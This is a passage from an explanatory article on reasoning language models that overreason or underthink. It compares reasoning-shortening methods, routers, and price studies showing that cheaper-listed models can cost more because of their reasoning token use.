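OpenAI's o3 came closest to reasoning the right amount. Qwen3-235B got a higher combined score with reasoning off than on, even though reasoning almost tripled its accuracy on the hard half. That result depends heavily on the 1,000-token cutoff. A correct answer that uses 1,600 reasoning tokens scores zero with this cutoff, but would score 0.84 with a cutoff of 10,000. The combined score therefore partly reflects a judgement about how much waste matters.

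The table also shows why an average token count can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 706 reasoning tokens on the easy half. If every reply had been that long, each correct answer would have scored about 0.3. The model actually scored 71.3%, so most of its replies must have been much shorter, with a few very long ones raising the average.

### Whether less overreasoning means more underthinking

Aggarwal and colleagues tested six pairings of a shortening method with a model. Five caused some underthinking, but the combined score still rose in four of the six because the gains on easy questions outweighed any losses on hard ones. The table shows four of the pairings, the first three with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the last with Qwen3-8B.

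| Method | Change in tokens, easy half | Change in tokens, hard half | Hard accuracy, before and after | Combined score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | −82% | −13% | 23.6% → 25.4% | 24.5% → 38.3% |
| VeriThinker | −41% | −49% | 23.6% → 19.4% | 24.5% → 27.4% |
| L1 | −12% | −76% | 23.6% → 21.8% | 24.5% → 20.8% |
| Model merging | −36% | −15% | 47.7% → 46.5% | 24.3% → 38.2% |

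The best results came from methods that cut more reasoning on easy questions than on hard ones. AdaptThink, which trains a model to decide when to think, was the only method that improved accuracy on the hard half of the questions. L1, which trains a model to keep to a requested length, removed most of the reasoning from hard questions and little from easy ones. AdaptThink's results support the idea behind adaptive thinking, but they carried over only partly to other subjects. It cut reasoning on easy questions by 82% in mathematics and by 37% elsewhere.

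The researchers also tried a router, a separate model that labelled each question simple or complex and switched a Qwen3 model's reasoning off or on accordingly. The average combined score rose to 46.9%, about twice the score with reasoning always on or always off. A perfect router would have scored 61.2%, but this one still sent many easy questions to the reasoning mode, where the models overreasoned as before.

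### Why the cheaper model can cost more

Companies charge for reasoning tokens even when users can't read them, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the actual costs of eight reasoning models on 12 tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and work with tools. In 32% of the 336 comparisons between two models on the same task, the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more over all the tasks.

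The main causes were differences in reasoning and in the number of steps the models took. On the same query, one model could use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another. In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens on a competition problem about a lottery, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both took a similar approach and reached the correct answer. Across the nine tasks in that version, excluding the cost of reasoning tokens reduced the average number of price reversals per task from 6.1 to 1.8.

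Some of the differences came from the settings the researchers chose. In the March version, they ran GPT-5.2 at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, and left extended thinking off for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower listed price, but only Gemini reasoned. The largest gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned, was about sixfold.

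More recent models show the same pattern. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, reports costs for 1,378 items. GLM-5.3 Flash costs $0.50 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But it averaged 1,460 reasoning tokens per item while the Gemini model used none, and the whole set cost $1.30 with GLM and $0.73 with Gemini. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same output price as GLM, averaged 751 reasoning tokens per item and cost $0.69 for the set.

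A model's reasoning length can also vary widely for the same request. Chen, Zhang and their colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition problems. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case, from GPT-5 Mini, it used 9.7 times as many. Since the user's words were identical each time, the variation comes from the randomness with which models choose tokens. This randomness makes small differences between users or settings hard to measure.

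Anthropic states that setting Claude Sonnet 5's effort to high is exactly the same as leaving it unset, because high is the default. But in *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) reports that on 30 competition problems, with five attempts at each, explicitly setting high effort cost an average of 8.0 cents per attempt, compared with 7.0 cents when the setting was left out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The median costs were almost identical, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so a few very long replies probably account for most of the gap.

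High token use alone doesn't prove that a model overreasoned. Moon points out that the price study analysed cost separately from answer quality, so a model that used ten times as many tokens may also have been right more often. The lottery problem is a better example of overreasoning, because both models were right and one needed far fewer tokens. Sun and colleagues provide even better examples, because they compared each model with itself on tasks it could solve at every effort level.
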